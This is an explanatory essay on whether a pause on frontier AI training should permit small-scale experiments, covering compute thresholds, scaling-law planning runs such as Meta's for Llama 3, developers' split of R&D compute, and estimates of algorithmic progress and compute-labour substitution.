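# Whether a pause on frontier AI training should permit small-scale research and experiments

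## What a training pause stops and what it leaves below the threshold

A training pause is a commitment or requirement to stop training frontier AI models (the most capable general models of the day) for a set time or until some condition is met. A single company can adopt a pause for itself, as OpenAI did in September 2026. Governments could also impose one on every developer by law or treaty, and several groups have drafted proposals for this. The usual aim is to gain time. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants training of the most powerful systems to stop until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control.

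Most pause proposals forbid training runs above a stated size. Developers also run many smaller experiments and use the results to design their next large run. A pause that consists only of a size limit permits these experiments, so a developer could end the pause with a better plan for its next model than it had at the start. People who favour a pause disagree about whether to allow such experiments.

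### Training runs and compute

A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers feed the model text cut into short pieces (tokens), compare its predictions of the next token with the actual one, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error, called the loss. Most of the training happens in pre-training, which uses a broad body of text. Post-training then trains the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding.

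"Compute" is the computing power used in AI training and experiments. Its unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP in a run measures the run's size. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares that total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed is a separate quantity, measured in FLOP per second, and the two are often confused because their names are similar.

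A short formula gives a fair estimate of a run's size:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, as explained in *Estimation* by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. Passing a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out the corrections takes about four more. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for any one token, N includes only the active parameters.

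DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest 2026 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The 6ND formula puts its training compute at 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula also matches the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) for its 405-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

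### Why pauses limit the size of a run

A rule against dangerous capabilities would be closer to what advocates of a pause want, but nobody knows a model's capabilities until it exists, and by then it may be too late. This is the main argument in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, which defends a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer can calculate a run's FLOP before starting it, and an inspector with access to the chips could check the figure. The total also tracks cost and, roughly, capability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that because very large runs cost millions of dollars, a high threshold spares small companies, universities and individual researchers. These rules therefore leave small experiments alone partly by design.

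The threshold is the amount of training compute above which a pause forbids a run or requires approval for it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent runs beyond a critical threshold. There is no agreement on the number. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists proposals whose strict bans begin anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The largest run known to Epoch AI, which trained Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A ban starting at 10^27 would therefore have permitted every run on record, while a ban starting at 10^24 would forbid runs using one five-hundredth of that compute.

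Whether a pause covers a model also depends on what the threshold measures. PauseAI would restrict any model with more than 10^12 parameters, any trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and any that its makers expect to exceed GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is just under the compute limit but well over the parameter limit.

Two weaknesses of training compute as a measure matter for small experiments. First, compute tracks capability only roughly, because better data and algorithms, which developers find largely by experiment, can make a smaller run produce a stronger model. Second, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out that estimates of "training compute" usually cover only the final pre-training run and leave out the test runs before it. Under that method, a developer could run a thousand trials for a model without adding to its official training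 compute. The European Union's AI Act counts more broadly. It includes compute from all activities meant to enhance the model before release, such as synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, though its examples do not mention discarded experiments.

### From thresholds to chips and days

The practical meaning of these numbers depends on hardware. When Meta trained Llama 3, it got between 380 and 430 trillion useful operations per second out of each Nvidia H100, the chip that researchers now use as a unit for comparing computing hardware. That is about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 3.5 × 10^19 per chip per day. The chip's peak speed is roughly two and a half times higher, but large runs lose time to memory and network delays, and Epoch AI puts typical utilisation at 30 to 50 per cent. At Meta's rate, runs of three sizes would take this long:

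| Size of run | 8 chips | 16 chips | 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 3.6 days | 1.8 days | 42 minutes |
| 10^22 FLOP | 36 days | 18 days | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 9.9 years | 5 years | 29 days |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says sixteen H100s would need 730 days to perform 10^24 FLOP, while the table gives five years. The institute's figure corresponds to chips running at peak speed throughout, which real training does not reach. Small experiments can be even slower than the table suggests. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), from Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models and tools, describes a standard test run that trains a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, using about 3 × 10^20 FLOP. At Meta's rate, eight H100s should finish that in about a day, but they took a day and a half.

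A single server holds eight chips, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 five of the top companies each used computing power equal to between about 0.6 and 1.7 million H100 chips. If a company with the equivalent of a million H100s gave one per cent of that to experiments, it could complete about 35 runs of 10^22 FLOP every day, each a hundredth of the size at which the strictest of the bans above applies. A limit on the size of single runs doesn't limit their total compute. A ban on runs larger than 10^24 FLOP would permit a thousand runs of 10^21, which together use as much compute as one run at the limit.

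### The work that remains

What would a developer do with such runs? Four kinds of work come up repeatedly in the debate.

Architecture research looks for better internal designs. In *mHC*, for example, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) changed how signals pass between a model's layers so that training stayed stable, and tested the change on models of 3, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

An ablation removes or changes one component of a model or training method to measure its effect. In an ablation of an earlier version of that design, Xie and colleagues found that one of its three parts accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 total reduction in loss.

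A hyperparameter sweep is a set of training runs with different settings, done to find the best ones. A team might train the same billion-parameter model at five learning rates, which set how far each correction moves the parameters, and keep the rate that gives the lowest loss.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of smaller models, that predicts how a larger model will perform. Meta fitted one to training runs of at most 10^22 FLOP and used it to estimate the best model size for a compute budget nearly four thousand times larger. The estimate was 402 billion parameters, and Meta built the model with 405 billion.

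*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' spending on R&D compute went to the final training of released models. The share was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 per cent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The final runs' share of actual FLOP is probably higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently. The remainder is also not all small-scale, since an unreleased model can be as large as a released one. Even so, a pause that stopped only the final runs would have left most of these companies' spending on R&D compute untouched.

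### Size and purpose

Sub-threshold research is any AI experiment or study whose individual runs stay below the threshold, whatever its purpose. Preparatory research is the part of it whose results would be used to design or improve a later frontier run. Because preparatory research is defined by its use, a rule based only on size cannot separate it from other sub-threshold research.

The work of Xie and colleagues is a clear case of preparation. They were all at DeepSeek, which built their design into DeepSeek-V4. One of their test runs trained the 3-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, which took at most 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) also swaps architectural parts and measures the effect, but in tiny Greek-English models. One of its runs, with about 120 million active parameters and 3 billion tokens, needs about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, or an hour and a half on a single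 H100 at Meta's rate. Nothing in the paper suggests that it is preparation for a frontier run.

Some ordinary research runs are as large as the runs used to plan frontier models. Meta's planning runs for Llama 3 started at 6 × 10^18 FLOP, only about three times the Greek-English figure. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a study of how models should grow as they cover more languages, trained a grid of 64 small configurations. By 6ND, they all used between about 4 × 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP, which is almost entirely within the range of Meta's planning runs, so lowering the threshold would not separate ordinary research from frontier planning.

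An experiment's purpose is also awkward to rely on because it can change after the experiment is over. Xie and colleagues repaired a design that other researchers had published in 2024. Whatever those researchers intended, their results were later used in a large run at another company. A verifier, the person or body that checks whether a developer or state is keeping to a pause, could have watched all the original runs without being able to know that this would happen.

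### Four possible answers

A pause can treat sub-threshold research in four broad ways.

- It can permit all of it. The rule then names a maximum run size and nothing else, and the verifier has to look only for large runs.
- It can ban some of it by subject, for instance work on more efficient training algorithms. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft has research restrictions of this sort next to its compute limits. PauseAI would consider a milder step, limits on publishing such algorithms.
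- It can limit the total amount. A research compute cap restricts the share or total of a developer's computing power that may go to capabilities R&D, meaning research and development that makes models more capable or cheaper to train, as opposed to safety work or serving customers. Many small runs then count together.
- It can ban nearly all of it, either by shutting down the hardware or by setting the threshold so low that a routine ablation exceeds it.

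The last option would extend a size rule to ordinary work. To catch Hugging Face's standard test run, the threshold would have to be below about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, which one server can reach in a day or so. PauseAI suggests that an international agency should approve new training runs above a certain size, and gives one billion parameters as an example, which is about the size of Hugging Face's test model. Hugging Face was preparing a 3-billion-parameter model for phones, trained on 11 trillion tokens. Even the final run, at about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, would have been legal under a 10^24 FLOP ban.

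The choice among the four options depends on whether a rule can stop the experiments that prepare for the next frontier run without also stopping research like the Greek-English study or the phone model, and on whether a verifier could tell if developers were obeying the rule.

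## How small experiments prepare a large training run

A frontier run can occupy thousands of chips for months, so developers try to settle its design before it starts. At Anthropic, the Science of Scaling team does this work. Its leader, Ted Moskovitz, describes the job as working out "how to turn compute into smarter models". Air Street Press, in *Turning compute into intelligence*, presents the team's work as a way to reduce uncertainty before the company uses the compute.

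Researchers usually propose a change, test it on a small model, repeat the test at several sizes and fit a scaling law to the results. They then carry the training settings over to the large model, choose the mixture of training data and commit to the large run. In practice the steps overlap, and a team may have to start over after a bad result.

### The first test

Researchers can propose a change without using any training compute, based on a published paper, a fault in the last model or a hunch. To test it, they train two small models that differ only in the proposed change, on the same data and for the same number of tokens. They then compare the models' losses and sometimes a few benchmark scores. Runs that differ only in their random starting values also end at slightly different losses, so the difference between the two models has to be larger than that noise. Hugging Face's standard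 test of this kind takes about 3 × 10^20 FLOP.

Several methods that are now standard took similarly little compute to develop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) adds up the compute used for all the experiments in the papers that introduced these methods. The Transformer, the architecture behind most of today's language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in little more than a day at the rate Meta achieved. AdamW, a widely used rule for adjusting a model's parameters, took 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP. FlashAttention, a faster way to do one of the Transformer's central calculations, took 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The true totals are higher, because published papers leave out many failed attempts.

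### Fitting a scaling law

One test at one size cannot show whether an improvement will survive in a much larger model, which is why DeepSeek tried its new layer connections at three sizes. With results at several sizes, a team can fit a curve and extend it:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. A sets the size of the rest of the loss, and α sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. The formula assumes that each run divides its compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. *LLMCarbon* (2023), which estimates the carbon footprint of language models, uses a longer version with separate terms for parameters and tokens.

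Suppose a team is choosing between two designs for a run of 10^26 FLOP and trains each of them at four smaller sizes. These losses are invented:

| | 10^19 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design P | 2.70 | 2.40 | 2.19 | 2.04 | 1.78 |
| Design Q | 2.60 | 2.38 | 2.21 | 2.08 | 1.82 |

Three successive tenfold increases in compute lower design P's loss by 0.30, 0.21 and 0.15. Each fall is about 0.7 times the one before, so 10^(−α) = 0.7 and α is about 0.155. If the pattern continues, the next four tenfold increases will lower the loss by 0.10, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.04, to 1.78 at 10^26 FLOP. Further increases would bring the loss closer to 1.70 but never below it, so E is 1.70. The fitted curve is L(C) = 1.70 + 877·C^(−0.155).

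The falls in design Q's loss shrink more slowly in absolute terms but start from a smaller gap. Its curve is L(C) = 1.70 + 213·C^(−0.125). Q does better than P at 10^19 and 10^20 FLOP and worse from 10^21 up. At full size, Q would need about twenty times as much compute as P to reach the same loss. The eight test runs together take 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 0.02 per cent of the full-size run's compute.

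If a lower threshold capped the team's runs at 10^20 FLOP, Q would win every comparison. The team might predict the crossing by fitting curves to many very small runs, but noise would make this harder. It could still prepare for a large run, but it would be more likely to choose badly.

A scaling law holds for one recipe, which is a combination of architecture, data and training method. A better recipe gives the developer a new, lower curve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, recently published the loss of thirteen of the company's models, and in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) he proposes loss as a common measure of progress for all developers. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then. Both larger runs and better recipes contribute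 to a trend over time, so it does not show how much of the change came from experiments.

### Meta's planning runs for Llama 3

Meta described this process in unusual detail for its 405-billion-parameter model, released in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the planning runs each used between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP and trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters.

Meta trained models of several sizes at each compute budget to find the best size for that budget. With 10^22 FLOP, a 16-billion-parameter model can be trained on about 104 billion tokens, and a model a quarter of that size on four times as many. A model that is too big is trained on too little text, while one that is too small cannot make full use of its training text. For each budget, Meta fitted a parabola to the models' losses and took the size at the lowest point as the best.

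Meta then fitted a second formula to those best points, which gave the ideal number of training tokens as 0.29·C^0.53, where C is training compute in FLOP. Extrapolating to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP gave an estimate of 16.55 trillion tokens, and from that the estimate of 402 billion parameters. Meta's final run used slightly fewer tokens.

Such a long extrapolation is sensitive to small errors. Meta's printed constants, with an exponent of 0.53, give only about 10.5 trillion tokens. Raising the exponent to about 0.538 gives 16.55 trillion, an increase of more than half. Meta had some protection against such errors because the parabolas became flatter as the budget grew, which means that a large model somewhat off the ideal size loses little performance.

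All of these planning runs would have been legal under a ban on runs above 10^22 FLOP, a limit a hundred times stricter than the one proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The final run used 3,800 times as much compute as such a ban would allow. Even fifty planning runs at the largest budget would together have used only 1.3 per cent as much compute as the final run. A limit of 10^21 FLOP would have ruled out the largest planning runs and increased the extrapolation to the final run from 3,800-fold to 38,000-fold.

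Meta also wanted to predict benchmark scores, which do not follow directly from loss. It first used the planning runs to predict how much probability the large model would give to the correct answers on a test. It then converted that probability into an accuracy score, using a curve fitted to the planning models and its older Llama 2 models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the forecast was only slightly too low. The older models helped because some had used more compute than any planning run. A developer would still have its older models during a pause.

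OpenAI had earlier made a similar forecast across a larger gap in compute. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a scaling law of the same form as L(C) above, fitted to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. At that ratio, test runs of up to 10^22 FLOP could forecast the loss of a 10^26 FLOP run. For comparison, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

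### Training settings and data

The best training settings change with the size of the model. Meta's peak learning rate was 3 × 10^(−4) for its 8-billion-parameter model, half that for the 70-billion-parameter model, and 8 × 10^(−5) for the largest. A rate that is too high can make training unstable, and one that is too low wastes compute. Testing a range of rates on the full-sized model would be too expensive, so developers test them on small models and use the results to choose the rate for the large one.

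One way to choose a large model's learning rate is to find the best rate at several sizes and extend the trend. Another is to change how the model scales so that the best rate stays roughly the same, as Yang, Hu and colleagues did in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They adjusted each layer's initial parameter values and learning rate according to its width, so that a training step has a similar effect in narrow and wide models. They then tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings for a 6.7-billion-parameter one, which outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7 per cent as much compute as the training run. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the original 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 at 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which would put the tuning at around 8 × 10^20. Some settings, such as those that prevent a model from memorising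 its training data, still need separate tuning.

Developers choose training data in much the same way. Meta trained several small models on each candidate mixture and used them to predict how a large model trained on it would perform. It then trained a larger model on the most promising mixture as a check. The final mixture was about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent text in languages other than English.

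Meta used a test that took less compute for small specialised datasets. It took an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through its training and trained it on another 40 billion tokens, 30 per cent of them from the new dataset, while lowering the learning rate to zero. By the 6ND formula, each test takes about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. However, the half-trained model had already used far more than 10^22 FLOP, since a model of this size passes that point after about 210 billion tokens and Meta's had been trained on trillions. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would permit these tests if it counted only the new training, but forbid them if it also counted the earlier training.

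These experiments give the developer a design, training settings, a data mixture and a forecast of the loss. Meta then used up to 16,000 H100s for its final run, which would take at least two months at the speeds it reported. During the run, a loss well above the predicted curve is a sign that something has gone wrong.

### Where small results fail to carry over

Some improvements seen in small models disappear in larger ones. When Meta gave its 8-billion-parameter model extra training on practice questions from two mathematics benchmarks, the model's scores improved by 24.0 per cent on one and 6.4 per cent on the other. The same training made almost no difference to the 405-billion-parameter model, probably because it could already reason well enough.

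A test can also miss a change that matters later. Meta tried preventing its model from connecting separate documents that were adjacent in the training text. This had little effect in ordinary pre-training but proved important when the company trained the model on very long texts. Other designs work at small sizes but become unstable in large models, as did the 2024 design that DeepSeek later repaired.

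A scaling law can be wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published an influential one which implied that developers should spend most extra compute on larger models and comparatively little on more data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), from DeepMind, found that model size and training data should grow at nearly the same rate. DeepMind's Gopher model had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about 325 billion tokens, but under the new law a model of that size should have been trained on 6.8 trillion. DeepMind then trained Chinchilla with a quarter of Gopher's parameters, about four times its data and roughly the same compute, and it performed better.

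Even a sound scaling law may not suit another developer's data. DeepMind projected 520 billion parameters and 11 trillion tokens for a run of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's fit, for slightly more compute, gave a smaller model and 50% more tokens. A developer that relied on published laws could therefore choose a different design than it would have chosen from its own planning runs, although the flat parabolas suggest that the mistake might not hurt performance much.

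Benchmark scores are harder to extrapolate than loss. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* documents tasks on which small models did no better than chance but larger ones suddenly did well. Someone looking only at the small models' scores would have predicted no progress. Meta's two-stage method reduces this problem because the probability of a correct answer rises more smoothly than the score, but it still needs some larger models to link that probability to the score.

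The method's largest gap today is in reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pre-training but does not reflect this later stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss, yet they scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A team preparing a model like o3 therefore needs experiments on reinforcement learning as well as a scaling law for pre-training loss.

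Because small results are unreliable, developers often test a new recipe again at larger sizes before the final run. Epoch AI notes that the industry calls these tests "derisking runs". Barnett notes that confirming a method at scale often takes much more compute than inventing it. Derisking runs are therefore the part of the preparation that a compute threshold is most likely to stop. A ban on runs above 10^22 FLOP would permit the search for ideas, the scaling laws and most of the sweeps, but it would forbid a derisking run at even a thousandth of the size of a 10^26 run. A threshold of 10^24 would permit derisking runs at a hundredth of that size.

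Some engineering work falls below a compute threshold even though it uses many chips. ZeRO, a method of spreading a model's memory over many chips, took almost no FLOP to develop, but Barnett estimates that its developers used hardware with a peak speed equal to about fifty H100s. A limit on the size of runs would not affect such work, but a limit on the number of chips would.

### How developers divide their compute

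The planning runs for Llama 3 used little compute compared with the final run. Yet final runs took only a small part of the spending on R&D compute at all three companies that Denain and Wu studied, partly because the companies also used compute for failed ideas and rehearsals.

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on training and research in 2024. It started from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. The research figure covered only part of the cost, which OpenAI was spreading over several years, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled it. The total was then $5 billion, of which about $500 million went to final runs. The estimate counts derisking runs as experiments.

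The figure is uncertain because the reports drew on documents that OpenAI had prepared for investors before the year was over, and because Epoch AI had to infer the cost of each model. For GPT-4.5, probably the most expensive, Epoch AI assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low values together give a cost of about $130 million, and the high values give about $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of the $5 billion, so a large error in this model's cost would not change the broad conclusion.

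Smaller developers may spend proportionally less on experiments, possibly because a company behind the frontier can copy what others have found to work. Hugging Face reported that the main run for the 3-billion-parameter model it built in 2025 took 276,480 chip-hours, while ablations and debugging took 161,280, or 37 per cent of the total. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in their figures for two Chinese companies and consider the evidence inconclusive. MiniMax, which gave the largest share to final runs, fitted the pattern, but Z.ai's split was much like OpenAI's.

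Less is known about how Anthropic divides its research compute, although its overall spending is clearer. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the company spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. In the first half of 2026, its compute bill was $8.9 billion. Most of this went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

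*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers the week of 13 to 20 July. Safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's AI R&D compute that week, and research driven by AI systems used about 12 per cent, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither figure separates experiments from final training runs, the split that matters most for a pause. Anthropic regards compute as one of the easier inputs to AI research to verify, according to Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, so audited figures could in principle show that split. They would have to cover much more than a week, because the share going to a final run may be large during the run and is zero at other times.

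## How much progress small experiments can produce

A developer that stops its final training runs but keeps the rest of its R&D compute can still experiment a great deal. Its progress depends on how much compute it needs to find an improvement, and on how much an improvement found in small runs helps in a large one.

### What past innovations cost to develop

Barnett's compute totals for the Transformer, AdamW and FlashAttention come from a survey of 36 innovations in pre-training. He started from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models of 2024 whose developers described their training in detail, and included the earlier models they build on. He counted only innovations the developers had used. The list covers architecture, data processing, more efficient arithmetic, scaling laws, the training procedure and ways to spread a training run over many chips.

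For each innovation, Barnett estimated the compute used for every model in the paper that introduced it, including ablations, and added up the results. Nine innovations took a negligible amount of compute. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, so their inventors could test them with a few training steps. The other innovations took from 2 × 10^18 FLOP, for a memory-saving way to compute part of the Transformer, to 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, for a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once.

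Barnett then asked how many of these projects would have fitted under a cap on total compute. His list gives these numbers:

| Cap on a project's total compute | All 36 innovations | The 8 innovations from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 14 | 0 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 18 | 0 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 24 | 1 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 3 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 36 | 8 |

A cap of 10^21 FLOP, roughly the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, would have blocked half of the innovations. A cap on hardware would have had a similar effect. Of the 23 innovations whose hardware Barnett could establish, 14 needed no more than about eight H100-equivalents. Two methods of spreading a model over many chips needed about 350 and 480 H100-equivalents, although they took almost no FLOP. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

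The innovations from 2024 used much more compute. Excluding those that used a negligible amount, the compute behind an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, on hardware equivalent to about 1,000 H100s, and Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress. But the trend reflects what researchers used, which may be more than they needed. Those with more chips tended to run larger experiments, and they might have learned nearly as much from smaller ones.

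The table also overstates what a typical pause would block, because it adds up the compute for all the runs in a project, while a pause threshold applies to each run separately. Meta's scaling-law work for Llama 3 took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP in total, so the table counts it as exceeding a 10^22 FLOP cap, although no single run did.

Other weaknesses make the costs look too low. The survey leaves out post-training, failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, and it cannot cover methods that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic kept secret. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would adapt by stopping unpromising runs earlier and favouring ideas that need only small tests.

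Another limit of counting innovations is that a tenfold improvement counts the same as a 5 per cent one, so half of the innovations could account for far more or far less than half of the progress.

### Improvements that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) measures innovations by their compute-equivalent gain. A new method that reaches the same loss as an old one with a third of the compute has a gain of 3.

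*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) compared 230 published models. It estimated that methods introduced between 2012 and 2023 had together produced a gain of about 22,000 times, while the Transformer alone had produced a gain of only about 7 times. Later researchers wanted to explain the combined estimate.

Gundlach and colleagues first ran ablations on a small Transformer, changing one component at a time, such as the rule for adjusting parameters or the way the model represents word order. Most changes gave a less than twofold gain. Multiplying all the gains, including the Transformer's advantage over its predecessor, predicted a 21.7-fold total, but the combined changes gave only 7.9-fold because the gains overlapped. Even with generous allowances for better data and other things they did not test, the total at this size stayed below 100-fold.

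To check whether the missing progress appears only in larger models, the team compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. They trained both at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer, and fitted a scaling law to each. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The fitted scaling exponents (α) were 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 2.4.

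Most other improvements save roughly the same fraction of compute at any size. A Transformer without four of the main refinements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's.

DeepMind's correction to Kaplan's scaling law becomes more valuable as training compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its benefit from the two laws and did not test it. Their formula gives a gain of 1.2x at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4x at 10^22 and more than 100x at 10^26. A developer training only small models would have lost little by following Kaplan's law.

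For a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, these estimates combine into a total gain of about 3,360. The move from the LSTM to an early Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the corrected scaling law for 3.7, and the other changes they included for only 2.6. Measured logarithmically, so that a gain of 10 counts as half of a gain of 100, the first two changes, which are scale-dependent, make up 88 per cent of the total.

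The extrapolation behind these numbers is very long. By the 6ND formula, the team's largest Transformer took about 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so they extended their curves 65,000-fold. Meta extended its own 3,800-fold. If the true gap between the two exponents is 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even if the curves match the measurements at 10^16 FLOP. Either way, the two large changes still account for most of the progress. The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning.

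### Finding a method and benefiting from it

Gundlach and colleagues think that a limit on compute would make scale-dependent methods both harder to discover and less useful. Their evidence is much stronger for the claim about usefulness. The Transformer took very little compute to invent, and its steeper scaling curve is visible in runs that Gundlach's team completed in three days on eight old chips. A researcher who fitted a curve to several small training runs would have had good reason to expect more from the Transformer at larger sizes.

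A method that performs worse than its rivals in small models but overtakes them in larger ones would be much harder to find through small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues raise this possibility but do not identify such a method. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites industry researchers who report the opposite problem, that many ideas succeed in small experiments and then scale poorly. A developer confined to small runs would therefore keep some methods that fail at larger scale and might reject a few that would have worked.

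*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published by the research organisation Forethought in August 2026, used an earlier version of the Gundlach figures to estimate progress at a fixed scale. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 13 months, compared with 7 months when training runs were also growing. Most of the progress at fixed compute still came from the Transformer. Forethought infers that a cap on training runs would hold back capabilities for longer than earlier estimates implied, and that there is less need to ban algorithmic research as well.

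That reasoning applies to a cap that stays in place. If the pause is temporary, the developer can later use its discoveries in a larger run, where they may help more than they did under the cap. Forethought gives the example of an algorithm with a gain of 3 today that might have a gain of 100 in the future with more compute.

Forethought also suspects that Gundlach and colleagues understate the role of scale, because they assigned mixture-of-experts models a constant gain of 2. Forethought cites two other estimates in which the gain grows with compute, one of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and one of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. Either would increase the share of progress that depends on scale.

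### Compute and labour

A limit on the size of runs also matters less if researchers can make up for it, perhaps by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from each one. Whether they can is disputed. The debate began over whether AI systems that do AI research could improve themselves very rapidly without more chips. Tom Davidson summarised the arguments in a 2025 essay, and Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the matter with data in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

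The central quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu use a standard economic formula:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). Suppose that compute and labour have equal weight and that both start at 1, which makes F equal to 1. Research effort then changes as follows:

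| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 10 times the labour, a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 3.0 |
| σ = 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1.0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2, extra researchers can more than make up for a large loss of compute. But no number of extra researchers can double the research effort if the elasticity is 0.5, because compute limits how many experiments they can run.

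Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies respond to such a change by using far more compute per employee, compute and labour are good substitutes. This approach gave an estimate of 2.58.

Whitfill and Wu then changed the definition of the compute input. Frontier models were growing, so testing ideas near the frontier required ever larger experiments. They therefore counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could afford. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour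 is useless without extra experiments.

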